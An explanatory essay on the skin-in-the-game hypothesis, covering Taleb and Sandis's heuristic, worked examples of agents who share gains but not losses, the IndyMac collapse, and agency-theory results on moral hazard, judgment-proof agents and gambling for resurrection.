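# Does Personal Exposure to Risk Make Decision-Makers Safer? The Skin-in-the-Game Hypothesis and Its Evidence

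## What does the skin-in-the-game hypothesis claim?

The skin-in-the-game hypothesis is that people whose decisions can harm others make safer decisions when they could be harmed too. Its best-known advocate is Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability and risk. He set it out in a 2014 paper with the philosopher Constantine Sandis, and at much greater length in a 2018 book. Economists had already worked on the underlying problem for decades, mostly in the study of contracts and insurance.

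Suppose one builder is building a house for her own family, and another is building the same house to sell to a stranger. Either could save money by pouring a shallower foundation. Nobody would see it once the floor was down, and the house would probably stand for many years. If it does fall, the builder who lives there loses her home and perhaps her life, while the builder who sold it has already benefited from the saving. Most people would rather buy the house that its builder meant to live in, and the hypothesis extends that intuition to everyone who takes risks that fall on others.

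Skin in the game means bearing a personal share of the harm one's decisions may cause, whether in money, liberty, reputation or bodily safety. Exposure is the size of the loss the decision-maker would suffer if the decision turned out badly. It is very large for a builder who will live in the house, but close to nothing for one who sells it, unless a court or an angry buyer can hold her responsible. Economists call the buyer, whose interests are at stake, the principal, and the builder, who decides for the buyer, the agent. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. It is hardest to control when the agent knows more than anyone who might check on her, as when a builder knows what lies under the floor and an inspector has to find out.

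The law sometimes caps exposure on purpose. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. A builder who trades through a company with little money may therefore keep her own savings even when a buyer loses far more than the company can pay.

The shallow foundation also carries a tail risk, meaning a rare, very large loss that past results may not reveal. An owner whose house has stood for twenty years has learned little about a foundation that gives way once in fifty years. Banks ran this kind of risk before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Mises Wire's *Under the Skin*, a review of Taleb's book, they bought mortgages relying on models that put the chance of a nationwide fall in US house prices close to zero, and they had only a few decades of data to judge by.

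### The rule and its scope

In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) present the idea as a heuristic, a rule of thumb simple enough to apply without calculation. In the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Behavioral Economics* in January 2014, they ask that anyone involved in an action that could harm others be "exposed to some damage, regardless of context".

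They worry mainly about tail risk that an agent hides from the principal, knowingly or not. They have in mind "fat-tailed" domains, where a single extreme event can be about as large as everything else on record combined, so a long run of good results proves very little. They show formally that an agent who shares in the gains, escapes the losses and answers only for past performance does well by choosing steady small profits that carry a small risk of disaster.

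Taleb and Sandis apply the rule to many groups, and their remedies differ more than the single formula suggests. Their most detailed complaint is about corporate managers. By their figures, investors in the US stock market ended up as much as two trillion dollars worse off between 2000 and 2010 than if they had held cash or Treasury bills, while managers collected more than four hundred billion dollars in pay. Managers who lose money do not hand back their bonuses, so Taleb and Sandis would make them absorb some of the losses. The figures show that managers prospered while shareholders lost, but not that managers with more at stake would have lost less. Forecasters rarely suffer from their forecasts, although people take more risk after seeing a numerical prediction, so Taleb and Sandis advise asking a forecaster what is in his own portfolio and ignoring everything else he says. Academic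 economists face no penalty when their models fail, and Taleb and Sandis don't propose one, only that somebody stop them from teaching practitioners.

Politicians in a small town feel shame when their mistakes hurt their neighbours, but Taleb and Sandis think this check disappears in large centralised states. They endorse the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's proposal that people who vote for war, or their relatives, should be subject to the draft. They also think cooks should taste their own food, hedge fund managers should put as much of their money as they can into their own funds, and helicopter mechanics should be ready to fly at random in the helicopters they maintain. In *Skin in the Game*, a short talk at Stanford, Taleb (2013) said the helicopter example came from a story someone had sent him from Brazil, where crashes supposedly became rarer after engineers had to take a half-hour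 ride every month, but he gave no figures.

Taleb and Sandis also qualify the rule in ways that critics often miss. The penalty need not match the harm in kind. They cite the Talmud's discussion of "an eye for an eye", which, if read literally, would let a blind man blind others without penalty. Money can serve instead, provided the loss is large enough to deter. A surgeon who amputates the wrong leg, for example, faces a lawsuit rather than the loss of his own leg. Damage to reputation can also be a penalty, since a surgeon whose mistakes are visible loses future patients. The rule is meant for situations where that check is too weak, either because the gains from a gamble outweigh any disgrace or because the agent can shift the blame. Finally, people have to use their own product only when they would need it. Barbers do not have to cut their own hair, and the maker of a cancer drug should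 take it only if he falls ill.

The hypothesis does not settle how much exposure is enough. A reviewer in Skeptic asked whether a football coach who puts young players at risk of brain damage should take blows to the head himself or whether losing the game is penalty enough, and whether Lincoln should have picked up a rifle at Gettysburg. Convertible penalties deal with the more extreme examples, but they leave the amount open, and Taleb has given more than one answer. At Stanford he said that even small losses would do, as long as the person has some disincentive. In the paper, Taleb and Sandis say that money managers lack enough skin in the game unless they have invested so heavily in their own funds that a bad event could leave them with a net loss. A banker who holds some shares in her bank but has already drawn ten times their value in bonuses meets the Stanford standard but not the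 one in the paper. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because when people with something at stake fail, a defender can always say that they did not have enough at stake.

### Changing behaviour, removing people, and fairness

People who argue for skin in the game often make several claims at once, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

The most familiar claim is that there is an incentive effect, meaning that exposure to risk changes how a given person behaves. A builder, for example, pours a deeper foundation because she will live in the house. A test would compare how the same people, or very similar ones, behave under more and less exposure. If they behaved alike, that would be evidence against the claim.

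Taleb puts more weight on the filter effect, in which exposure removes reckless or incompetent people after they fail, whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour. Bad drivers eventually crash and stop endangering others. An unskilled forecaster who has to bet on his own forecasts goes bankrupt. In the opening pages of *Skin in the Game* (Penguin, 2019), Taleb calls skin in the game "more filter than deterrence" and says that transport became safer because the system learned by losing its bad pilots and drivers, which is different from individuals learning from their errors. Taleb and Sandis connect the two effects to two kinds of dangerous person. Someone who knowingly hides risks responds to a penalty in the short term. Someone who has mistaken luck for skill does not know that he is taking a risk, so the threat of loss cannot make him careful, and only his eventual failure removes him.

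This kind of filter does not protect the passengers of the pilots it removes. "They died, and their passengers died," Taleb said of incompetent pilots in a talk at Google about the book. The filter benefits later passengers, and only if failures come early enough, and separate bad pilots from unlucky ones well enough, to leave a better group behind. A study comparing the daily conduct of people with and without exposure could find no difference even if the filter was working. Evidence against the filter would show that people leave after failures but the results of those who stay do not improve.

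Exposure can also change who takes a job or a risk in the first place, an effect called selection. A fund that makes its managers invest their own savings may attract careful people or very confident gamblers. Either way, a researcher who compares its managers with those of another fund has to separate the effect of the stakes from differences between the people.

The remaining claim is moral, that exposure is fair whatever it does to behaviour. A reviewer points out in *Minding the Consequences* that Taleb thinks those who decide have an obligation to share in the harm. In the paper, Taleb and Sandis treat the rule as a constraint on all moral theories and political programmes. They argue that we should be suspicious of anyone who uses one to justify keeping the gains from a risk and passing the harm to somebody else. They find the same demand for symmetry in the Golden Rule and in Kant's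 test of whether you could will your maxim as a universal law, but admit that each such principle is faulty as worded. The Golden Rule, for example, seems to require a person who would like a kiss to kiss someone else. Taleb prefers the negative version, often known as the Silver Rule: do not treat others as you would not like them to treat you.

They also apply the rule to moral luck, the question of how much blame should depend on things outside a person's control. When two drivers are equally reckless but only one kills a pedestrian, the philosopher Bernard Williams, as they read him, thought the unlucky driver guilty of something worse, while Kantians blame both only for reckless driving. Taleb and Sandis agree with the Kantians that the two are equally guilty, but they hold that reckless driving of a certain kind is as bad as manslaughter even when nobody dies, because the driver took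 on the risk of killing someone. For the same reason, they reject bad luck as an excuse when a person could reasonably have foreseen it. If a type of action ends in tragedy one time in a thousand, a person can't do it thousands of times and then offer the excuse that each act was unlikely to go wrong.

Accident rates cannot settle whether it is wrong to impose a danger on others that one would refuse to share. Even if making helicopter mechanics fly had no effect on crashes, someone who objects to imposing such a danger could still support the rule. The fairness and incentive claims can also conflict. Nader's proposal would expose legislators' relatives to the draft. That might work very well as an incentive, since many parents fear more for their children than for themselves, but it seems unfair because the child did not vote for the war.

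### How the 2018 book widened the claim

Taleb's book *Skin in the Game* applies the idea to much more than risk control. Taleb told an audience at Google that he came up with a different story every time he tried to explain the book. Perezgonzalez's *Book Review* (2018) identifies four main topics: symmetry in human affairs, the sharing of information in transactions, a definition of rationality tied to survival, and the reliability of knowledge. In the introduction, quoted in Moros's reading notes, *Skin in the Game*, Taleb says he means a share of the harm, and warns readers not to mistake the idea for "just an incentive problem" or for a share of the benefits. He adds that skin in the game is necessary for understanding the world.

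The argument for that addition is that people learn from facing consequences. Taleb expects a trade to deteriorate when its members answer to one another, as academics do, rather than to customers, as plumbers do. Kling writes in *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing* that Taleb wants as many decisions as possible moved down from distant officials, who do not feel the results, to people who do. Perezgonzalez finds an unresolved contradiction in the survival test. If whatever has lasted counts as rational, then so does the academic world that Taleb attacks, because it has lasted too.

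Two of the book's additions concern safety. First, Taleb claims in *Skin in the Game* that forcing people to have skin in the game corrects the imbalance between those who take risks and those who bear the consequences "better than thousands of laws and regulations". The 2014 paper was more modest and offered the heuristic as something private people could adopt without the state, as when a customer agrees to buy only from a cook who eats his own food. Second, Taleb writes in the Penguin edition that "those who don't take risks should never be involved in making decisions". This goes beyond setting a condition on how people decide and bars some of them from deciding.

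His leading example is Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary who received more than $120 million from Citibank in the decade before the 2008 crash and returned none of it when taxpayers rescued the bank. The case clearly illustrates missing exposure, but it is weaker evidence that exposure would have helped, because that depends on whether Rubin saw the danger and what he would have done differently with his fortune at risk.

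### Necessary, sufficient, or helpful on average

Taleb and Sandis call their rule "certainly necessary" and "perhaps not sufficient". The wording matters because much of the argument over skin in the game consists of evidence against a claim the other side did not make.

Taleb and Sandis do not claim that everyone with enough at stake acts safely, which people who ruin themselves along with others would refute. They cite work by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and, as Taleb and Sandis put it, "end up taking more risk because they have skin in the game". They reply that such executives at least have a greater chance of personal ruin, an argument that relies on exposure to filter out people who take bad risks.

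The claim that exposure is necessary is bolder. Taleb and Sandis say that no other method of managing risk can replace it when one person gets the gains, another bears the losses, and nobody can see the danger from outside. The claim would be contradicted by decision-makers in that position who have little to lose but are still reliably safe, for example because of inspection, training or conscience. But Taleb and Sandis count reputation as skin in the game, and nearly everyone with a job has some reputation to lose, so a determined defender could attribute any good safety record to exposure. The claim can be tested only if one fixes in advance what counts as exposure and how much of it a person needs.

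Most of the research bears on a third reading, that more exposure makes people safer on average, other things being equal. The summary of EconTalk's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb on Skin in the Game*, an interview about the paper, makes a claim of this kind, that decision-makers who share in the losses are "more likely" to be prudent. A set of good comparisons in which added exposure left safety unchanged or made it worse would count against this reading, but a single reckless owner or careful bureaucrat would not. The best comparisons come from natural experiments, where a change in law or circumstance exposes some people but not similar others. This reading does not follow from the claim that exposure is necessary for safety. A builder who will live in the house but knows nothing about soil may build no more safely with even more to lose. People drafting rules need this third reading because they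 usually have to choose between more exposure and less.

### Three meanings of "safer"

Researchers testing whether exposure makes people safer have measured different things. Some measure the risk taken, such as how fast a driver goes or how volatile a bank's investments are. Others count failures, such as banks that close or houses that collapse. A third measure is harm to other people, such as depositors' losses or passengers' deaths.

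A decision can be safer by one measure and more dangerous by another. A surgeon who fears a lawsuit may turn away the most difficult patients, and his failures will become rarer while the people he refused go without an operation. A driver who buys a heavier car to protect herself may do more harm to anyone she hits. A bank can take little day-to-day risk by any measure its regulators use and still hold mortgage investments of a kind that fails once in a generation.

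Taleb and Sandis want to prevent harm to others, above all the rare and very large kind. Taleb does not object to risk-taking itself. He admires people who risk their own money and lives, and at Google he told his listeners to take all the risks they liked as long as they would still be there tomorrow. Rare disasters are hard to study because a sample of ten or twenty years may contain none, so most researchers have had to study risk-taking or ordinary failures, which are easier to observe. A finding that exposed managers hold less volatile investments therefore supports the hypothesis only to the extent that low volatility goes with a lower chance of disaster. Taleb and Sandis's own argument about hidden tail risk is a reason to doubt that it always does.

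## How could bearing the downside make a decision-maker safer?

Taleb and Sandis support their warning about hidden tail risk with a short calculation. They consider an agent, such as a fund manager, who invests a principal's money over many periods. She takes a share of the gain after every good period. After the first bad period, the principal dismisses her, but she bears none of the loss. They calculate her expected income from different investments to find which she would choose if she cared only about her pay.

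### Sharing the gains but not the losses

Let γ be the manager's share of the gains, E⁺ the average gain in a good period, and F⁺ the chance that any one period is good. The chance that she has exactly three good periods and then a loss is F⁺ × F⁺ × F⁺ × (1 − F⁺), and the chances for other numbers follow the same pattern. On average she has F⁺/(1 − F⁺) good periods before the first loss. Each of them earns her γ × E⁺ on average, so over the whole job she can expect about

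γ × E⁺ × F⁺/(1 − F⁺)

The size of the loss does not appear in the formula, because she loses only her job whether the fund is down by a thousand dollars or a billion. Only the frequency of losses matters to her, so she would accept an investment that made losses rarer even if it made them so much larger that the principal lost money on average.

Suppose her share, γ, is 0.2, and she can choose between two strategies. Strategy A gains 1 (say, a million dollars) with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 1. Strategy B gains 1 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 25.

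| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per period | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Good periods before the first loss, on average | 1.5 | 19 |
| Manager's expected reward if she bears none of the loss | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Manager's expected reward if she bears 20% of the loss | 0.1 | −1.2 |

Strategy B loses the principal's money, but the manager picks it because she expects to earn more than twelve times as much from it as from A. If she also has to bear 20% of the final loss, and has the money to pay it, she gives up 0.2 under A and 5 under B, and A becomes the better choice for her. She now takes a fifth of the losses as well as a fifth of the gains, so whatever is best for the fund is also best for her. This is the simplest form of the incentive effect, which changes her choice without making her more honest or teaching her anything about investing.

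Her share of the loss has to be large enough, though. If she bore only 10% of it, she would expect 0.2 from A and 1.3 from B, and would still pick B. She switches to A once her share reaches a little under 15%. Taleb's remark at Stanford that even small losses would be enough is wrong for this manager.

Taleb and Sandis count lost future earnings as skin in the game, so losing the job is also a kind of exposure. But here it makes her choice worse. Even if she earned a flat salary and no share of the gains, she would still choose B, because she would keep her job for 20 periods on average, compared with 2.5 under A. Losing the job is the same penalty whether the loss is small or large, so it gives her a reason to avoid frequent losses, when the principal most needs her to avoid large ones.

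The formula assumes many periods with independent results. A manager who planned to leave after five periods would have a 77% chance of never seeing B's loss. She would expect about 0.86 from B instead of 3.8, still well above the 0.28 from A. The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because mortgages from the same boom tend to go bad together. A lender's good years therefore come in long runs, and a run of them is poor evidence about the next year.

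The example also assumes that the manager knows the odds. Taleb and Sandis think that in practice neither side may be able to estimate the chance of a disaster, but that the agent still knows which disasters would not affect him. That may be all he needs to hide risk, because he can take risks whose losses would fall on other people. Once he shares in every loss, he has no such risks to choose. But sharing losses does not deter an agent who thinks the disaster is impossible, and that belief is one explanation for how some bank chiefs acted before 2008.

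### When success attracts more money

The principal could stop strategy B after noticing that it loses money on average, but its record will usually look excellent. Its average result is −0.3, and 95% of periods turn out better than that. Taleb and Sandis find the same pattern in the fat-tailed distribution behind the "eighty-twenty" rule. When the extremes are losses instead of gains, more than 90% of results are better than the true average.

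Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, adds that disasters tend to be missing from the data because the firms that suffered them no longer exist. The survivors' records make average results look too good and the risk too small. He also found that a single day accounted for 79% of the kurtosis in 56 years of daily data on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Kurtosis is a standard measure of how prone data are to extreme values. An analyst whose data left out that day would have judged the risk very differently.

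So far the manager has always handled the same amount of money. In practice, investors send more money to managers with good records, and firms promote them. Taleb and Sandis therefore let the amount grow at a constant rate until the first loss. The manager's expected reward is her cut of an average gain times a multiplier. They report that when nine periods in ten are good, this multiplier rises from 5.47 with no growth to 445.59 when the fund grows by about 35% a period.

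Those figures correspond to a limit of 20 periods, and they exaggerate the effect of growth. The sum behind them leaves out managers who get through all 20 periods without a loss, and it calculates the bonus for every good period as if the fund had already reached its size at failure. Adding up the bonuses period by period gives about 7.9 and 272. Growth then multiplies her expected reward by 34 rather than 81, which is still a very strong reason to hide losses. Growth also makes the eventual loss larger. After ten good periods at that rate, the fund is twenty times its original size, and the same bad investment loses twenty times as much.

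Their example is IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender whose risk, in their account, kept growing as long as no losses appeared, until it collapsed. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) fits this account. It reports that the bank's assets grew from nearly $5 billion in mid-2000 to over $30 billion in early 2008. In 2006 alone, the bank made $90 billion of loans, most of which it meant to sell. It often did not check borrowers' incomes. Its adjustable-rate loans earned a profit of 3% that year, compared with 0.9% for the conventional loans it sold to government-sponsored companies.

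IndyMac's senior managers saw as early as 2004 that property values might fall, yet the bank's reserves against bad loans shrank as a share of its lending until 2007. Its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, took the bank's growth and profit as evidence that its managers were capable. The market for IndyMac's loans collapsed in late 2007, and the regulator closed the bank in July 2008. By the end of that year, the government's deposit insurer expected to lose $10.7 billion on the failure.

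IndyMac is good evidence that a run of profits can reassure a supervisor while the danger grows. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of managers' personal exposure, because the lender could have grown and collapsed the same way whatever its managers had at stake. To judge whether exposure would have helped, we would need to know what they stood to lose and how managers of similar lenders behaved with more of their own money at risk.

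### Removing people who fail

The filter effect works only if people who fail cannot come back, as when a crash takes a bad driver off the road for good. Taleb and Sandis write that skin in the game creates an "absorbing state" for the agent, a term from probability for a state that nobody can leave, such as death or bankruptcy. An adviser who passes every loss to his clients never enters such a state, so he can ruin one set of clients and start again with the next.

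A filter can also remove the wrong people. Suppose 100 managers follow strategy A and another 100 follow strategy B. A is the better strategy overall but produces losses more often. If principals dismiss each manager after a first loss, about 8 of the managers using A are left after five periods, compared with about 77 of those using B.

Now suppose nobody is dismissed, but each manager starts with savings of 2 and bears 20% of every loss. A bad period costs a manager using A only 0.2, so she can carry on, while a manager using B goes bankrupt the first time she loses. The filter now removes the right people because each manager's penalty depends on how much harm she did. But it is no faster, and 77 of the managers using B are still in business after five periods.

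The filter makes people safer only if decision-makers face the same kind of decision repeatedly. Drivers do, but a leader who takes a country into a disastrous war may never face another such decision, and removing him afterward protects nobody from that war.

Other people must also be able to see the failure and trace it to the person responsible. A car crash is visible at once, but Taleb and Sandis acknowledge that the harm a bureaucrat does may appear years later, when nobody can trace it to him.

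Finally, the failure has to be small enough for others to survive. A restaurant that poisons its customers closes, and diners go elsewhere. But if one bank's collapse brings down the others, there may be no better-run banks left to take its place. This is one reason Taleb and Sandis prefer small, local institutions. Where decision-makers cannot be made to share the harm, they would change the system so that mistakes do less damage.

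These conditions make the filter least reliable for tail risk. If each period were a year, about half of the managers using B would still be in business after 13 years, and many of them could retire before the strategy failed. A strategy that failed once in a hundred years would usually not fail during its inventor's career, and its first failure might be one that other people could not survive.

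### A stake as a signal

A voluntary stake can also protect a principal by revealing what the agent believes, even if it doesn't change the agent's behaviour or remove anyone. An entrepreneur who wants money for a project usually knows more about it than investors do, and has good reason to exaggerate. In *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, Leland and Pyle (1977) describe how investors who cannot tell good projects from bad may pay a price that reflects average quality. That price can attract owners of bad projects, and eventually even good projects may fail to raise money.

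Leland and Pyle's solution is for investors to look at how much of the project the entrepreneur keeps. He dislikes risk and would normally prefer to spread his savings widely, so he will keep a large share of one project only if he expects it to do well. In their model, investors can work out the project's value exactly from the share he keeps.

In their worked example, investors value a project at exactly its cost if the entrepreneur keeps none of it. If he keeps a fraction α, they value it at more than its cost, and the premium is proportional to −ln(1 − α) − α, where ln is the natural logarithm. Keeping 50% instead of 20% makes the premium about eight times as large, and keeping 80% makes it 35 times as large. The drawback for the entrepreneur is that he holds more of his own project than he would if he could prove that it was good.

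Taleb makes the same point informally about companies that carry their owner's name, which he takes as a sign that the owner has something to lose. An investor or customer who reads such signals correctly can avoid agents who will not back their own work. However, the signal's reliability depends on the agent's judgement. Leland and Pyle assume that the entrepreneur knows the true quality of his project, but a real entrepreneur may invest his life savings because he overestimates it.

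A stake also reveals less when it is compulsory. If the law made every entrepreneur keep 20% of his project, investors would learn nothing from a 20% stake, and only a larger one would set him apart. Taleb and Sandis call their heuristic mandatory, but a cook's agreement to eat his own food reveals something about the food only if he could have refused.

### What economists had already worked out

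In 1776, Adam Smith warned that company directors would not watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) open *Theory of the Firm* with that passage, then work out what happens as an owner's stake shrinks. A manager who owns the whole firm pays the full cost of every dollar he spends on a grander office. If he sells 5% of the shares, the same dollar costs him 95 cents, so he spends a little more.

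Jensen and Meckling call the resulting costs agency costs. These include what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing his own good behaviour, and any loss that remains despite both. More exposure and better monitoring are both ways to reduce the total.

They also explain why nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000. He would want investments with a small chance of an enormous profit, because he would keep most of the profit and leave most of any loss to the lenders. This is almost the reverse of strategy B, which produces steady small gains and a rare disaster. Neither the owner nor the fund manager bears much of the loss, but he gains from the size of a win, while she earns money for as long as she avoids a loss. A strategy that gained 19 with a chance of 0.05 would bring in as much per period on average as B,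 before losses, but the manager could expect only 0.2 from it because she would probably lose her job in the first period. A lack of exposure can therefore make an agent's results either volatile or unusually steady, depending on how the agent earns money.

In Jensen and Meckling's model, investors expect the owner to misbehave and offer less for the firm's shares or bonds, so the owner himself bears the expected cost of his misconduct. That gives him a reason to limit what he can do, for instance by hiring an independent auditor. But investors who cannot see a tail risk will not pay less because of it, so the agent has no reason to offer them protection. Taleb and Sandis have this situation in mind when they argue that nothing can replace skin in the game.

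Standard theory also treats exposure as having a drawback. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Bengt Holmström (1979) studied contracts for agents whose effort the principal cannot see. One example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine will run on average. On a flat fee, he would make no effort. Under the best available contract, he earns very little if the machine breaks down at once and more the longer it runs, and he makes half the effort that would be ideal if the principal could watch him.

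A stronger incentive would make the repairman work harder, but it would also penalize him when machines sometimes break down despite good work. In Holmström's words, the agent has to "carry excess responsibility for the outcome". The repairman dislikes that risk, so the principal has to pay him to accept it. The principal can avoid this extra payment only if the agent does not mind risk, as was assumed of the fund manager in the earlier example.

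Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a formula for the best share of the outcome for an agent to bear when pay rises in a straight line with results. That share is smaller when the agent dislikes risk more and when luck affects the outcome more. Taleb and Sandis ask for some exposure regardless of context, without adjusting for either factor, though they do not say that everyone should bear the same amount.

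Holmström also argues that a penalty should depend on what the outcome reveals about the agent's conduct. Suppose that locking the door makes a burglary less likely but has no effect on how much burglars take. The best insurance policy then makes the householder pay a fixed sum after any burglary, and the insurer pays the rest. Making the householder bear a share of every extra dollar lost would add to his risk without giving him any further reason to lock the door. With strategies A and B, however, the size of the loss can reveal what the manager chose. Only B can lose 25, so a heavy penalty for a loss of that size makes sense.

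The economist James Mirrlees took this reasoning to an extreme, in a result that Holmström describes in the lecture. If outcomes follow a bell curve and effort raises their average, a terrible outcome is overwhelming evidence that the agent was slacking. By punishing the agent severely for terrible outcomes and not at all otherwise, the principal can do almost as well as if she could see his effort. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic.

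The argument also depends on thin tails. In a fat-tailed domain where effort only shifts the average, the worst disasters happen to careful and careless people almost equally often, so punishing people for them would mostly punish bad luck. But if carelessness makes a disaster ten times as likely, the disaster is good evidence of carelessness, whatever its size. The case for heavy exposure to tail risk is therefore strongest where the decision-maker has real control over the chance of disaster, as a builder does through the foundation.

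Taleb and Sandis say that Holmström's 1979 paper came close to their concern. In his basic model, both sides agree on the odds of each outcome, and the principal's only difficulty is that she cannot see what the agent does. Taleb and Sandis start from a world in which the odds cannot be learned from the record either. They also add the filter, which has no place in the basic model because the only agent there is one whose abilities the principal already knows. Holmström would weigh the benefit of more exposure against the extra pay an agent would demand for accepting it, while Taleb and Sandis do not see that cost as a reason to do without exposure.

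## When should exposure fail, or make things worse?

Exposure can fail when the decision-maker can't pay her share of the loss. The fund manager in the earlier example gave up strategy B, with its steady gains and rare disasters, because she had to bear 20% of the final loss and was assumed to be able to pay it. Her share of B's loss is 5. If she has only 2 to lose, she can expect 1.8 from B and 0.1 from A, so she goes back to B. The penalty changes her choice only if she can lose more than 3.7. Writing a larger share of the loss into her contract wouldn't help her principal, because she would still have only 2 to pay.

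Exposure can also fail because the penalty is too weak to matter, or because it gives people a reason to take more risk or to hide what they have done.

### Limited means

Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they cannot pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such people behave when the law holds them liable. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. She may therefore take up activities that do more harm than good and take too little care over them. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

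Suppose a contractor could cause an accident costing $100,000, and a $2,000 precaution at her own expense would cut the chance of it from 5% to 1%. The precaution is worth taking, since it prevents $4,000 of expected harm. But if she has only $30,000 to lose, it reduces her own expected loss by only $1,200, so she doesn't take it. She would take it if she had more than $50,000 to lose.

That threshold is lower under a negligence rule, where she pays only if she failed to take proper care. Taking the precaution then frees her from all liability, so it saves her 5% of what she owns instead of 4%, and owning $40,000 is enough to make it worthwhile. But a court has to know what proper care would have been, and it often won't for the hidden tail risks that worry Taleb and Sandis.

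Compulsory insurance is a common remedy. The contractor has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, because 70% of her premium would pay for losses she would not otherwise bear. If the law makes her buy it, a fair premium is $5,000 without the precaution and $1,000 with it, so she takes the precaution. The premiums bring the expected losses forward and spread them over time, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, although she has no more assets at risk than before.

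This works only if the insurer can see whether the contractor takes the precaution. Otherwise it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully covered contractor saves nothing by being careful. Insurance then makes a contractor with $60,000, who would have taken the precaution uninsured, more dangerous.

Lawmakers could instead restrict risky activities to people with enough assets. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are about $100,000. Requiring owners to have $2 million would exclude some who could pay for the expected harm and might have run the plant carefully. Shavell (2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*) again treats this exclusion as a drawback of such rules. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it is expensive for society.

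In the fund manager's case, the principal has a cheaper solution, which is to hold back all her bonuses until the first loss and then take her share of the loss from both the bonuses and her savings of 2. After 15 good periods she has enough to pay the full 5. She now expects to lose about 0.24 over the whole job if she chooses B, so she prefers A. Deferred pay works here because she earns the bonuses from the risky strategy and cannot spend them before the loss occurs.

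### One life

An engineer who owns a dam and lives below it may still have too little reason to make it safe. Suppose a safety measure would cost her $10 million and reduce the chance of a collapse by one in ten thousand. If she values her own life at $10 million, the measure is worth $1,000 to her. If 100,000 people live in the valley and their lives are worth as much as hers, it is worth $100 million to them all. Her own loss in a collapse would be the same however many neighbours she had. Raising the penalty can't correct this, because she would already lose her life. Bankruptcy and life imprisonment also can't be increased in proportion to the number of people harmed.

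Sharing a danger still does some good. A pilot who wants to survive a landing also protects her passengers, whether there are four or four hundred. But she takes only about as much care as a passenger would take for himself, and omits the extra care that the other lives would justify. This omission matters little when a precaution takes little time or money, as with a checklist before take-off, but a great deal when it takes a lot of either.

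A career is also short compared with the life of a society. Taleb makes this point himself in a draft chapter quoted in Kurt Cobb's *Ruin is forever (revisited)* (2018): "I have a finite shelf life; humanity should have an infinite duration." Suppose that every decision of a certain kind carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruining everyone. Somebody who makes forty of them in a career runs a total risk of 0.4%, which she might accept for a good salary, as people accept the risks of mining or deep-sea fishing. Over 250 such careers, the chance of ruin is 63%, even though each person had her own life at stake and may have judged the risk sensibly from her own point of view.

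### A gain that outweighs the penalty

A mountain guide may want to be the first to lead a paying party up a difficult face. He is on the same rope as his clients and will probably die if they do. But if they succeed, he will be famous and have bookings for years, which is much more than his clients will gain from a good holiday. He may reasonably accept a chance of death that they would refuse if they understood it.

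If the fund manager can pay 20% of every loss, she expects 1.3 less from B than from A. She would choose B again if it brought an extra gain worth more than 1.3 to her, such as a reputation for brilliance or a better job offer.

The decision-maker's gain may also be escape from another danger. Suppose a captain steers across a reef at night because pirates are chasing him. If the pirates would kill everyone on board, his passengers may want him to try it. If the pirates want only him, he is risking the passengers' lives to save his own, and the danger of drowning with them does not stop him.

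A principal can sometimes remove the gain instead of adding to the penalty, for example by capping a bonus. Fame is harder to remove, and the captain's wish to survive is impossible to remove.

### Gambling for resurrection

In the cases so far, a penalty was too weak to prevent a risk, but a penalty can also encourage one. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can take a sure gain of 1 or flip a coin to win or lose 10. With plenty of money, she should take the sure gain, because the flip is worth nothing on average. But if she has only 2 left and cannot lose more than that, the flip is worth 4 to her on average. She prefers the flip whenever she has less than 8. Earlier losses can therefore make a careful person reckless without changing her character. Taking a desperate risk because one already faces ruin is called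 gambling for resurrection.

Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, prove that adding a fallback always makes people less averse to risk, a general result that covers both this gambler and the judgment-proof contractor. They study a person who, after seeing how a risk turned out, can swap the result for a fallback such as bankruptcy or another job. She would swap any result worse than the fallback, so all such results are worth the same to her. Adam Smith had noticed that limited liability encouraged people to "become adventurers in joint stock companies" when they would never have risked their fortunes in a private partnership. The paper also proves the converse, that a fallback could explain any observed fall in risk aversion, so an observer can't tell from a reckless banker's choices alone whether she loves risk or has a good fallback.

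Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, apply the idea to war. In their model, a head of state knows more than the citizens about how a foreign war is likely to go. He may also be more adventurous, or more timid, than they would like. The citizens cannot tell afterwards whether the war was a sensible decision, so they judge him by how it ended and remove him if it ended badly. The threat of removal discourages adventurous leaders from starting wars, but citizens also remove leaders who made the best possible decision and were unlucky.

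The same threat of losing office can keep a losing war going. The leader expects to lose office if he stops fighting. If he continues, he will probably lose office later, but the war might go better. The citizens would stop the war if they knew what he knows, but he continues it because the extra deaths and expense add little or nothing to his own punishment.

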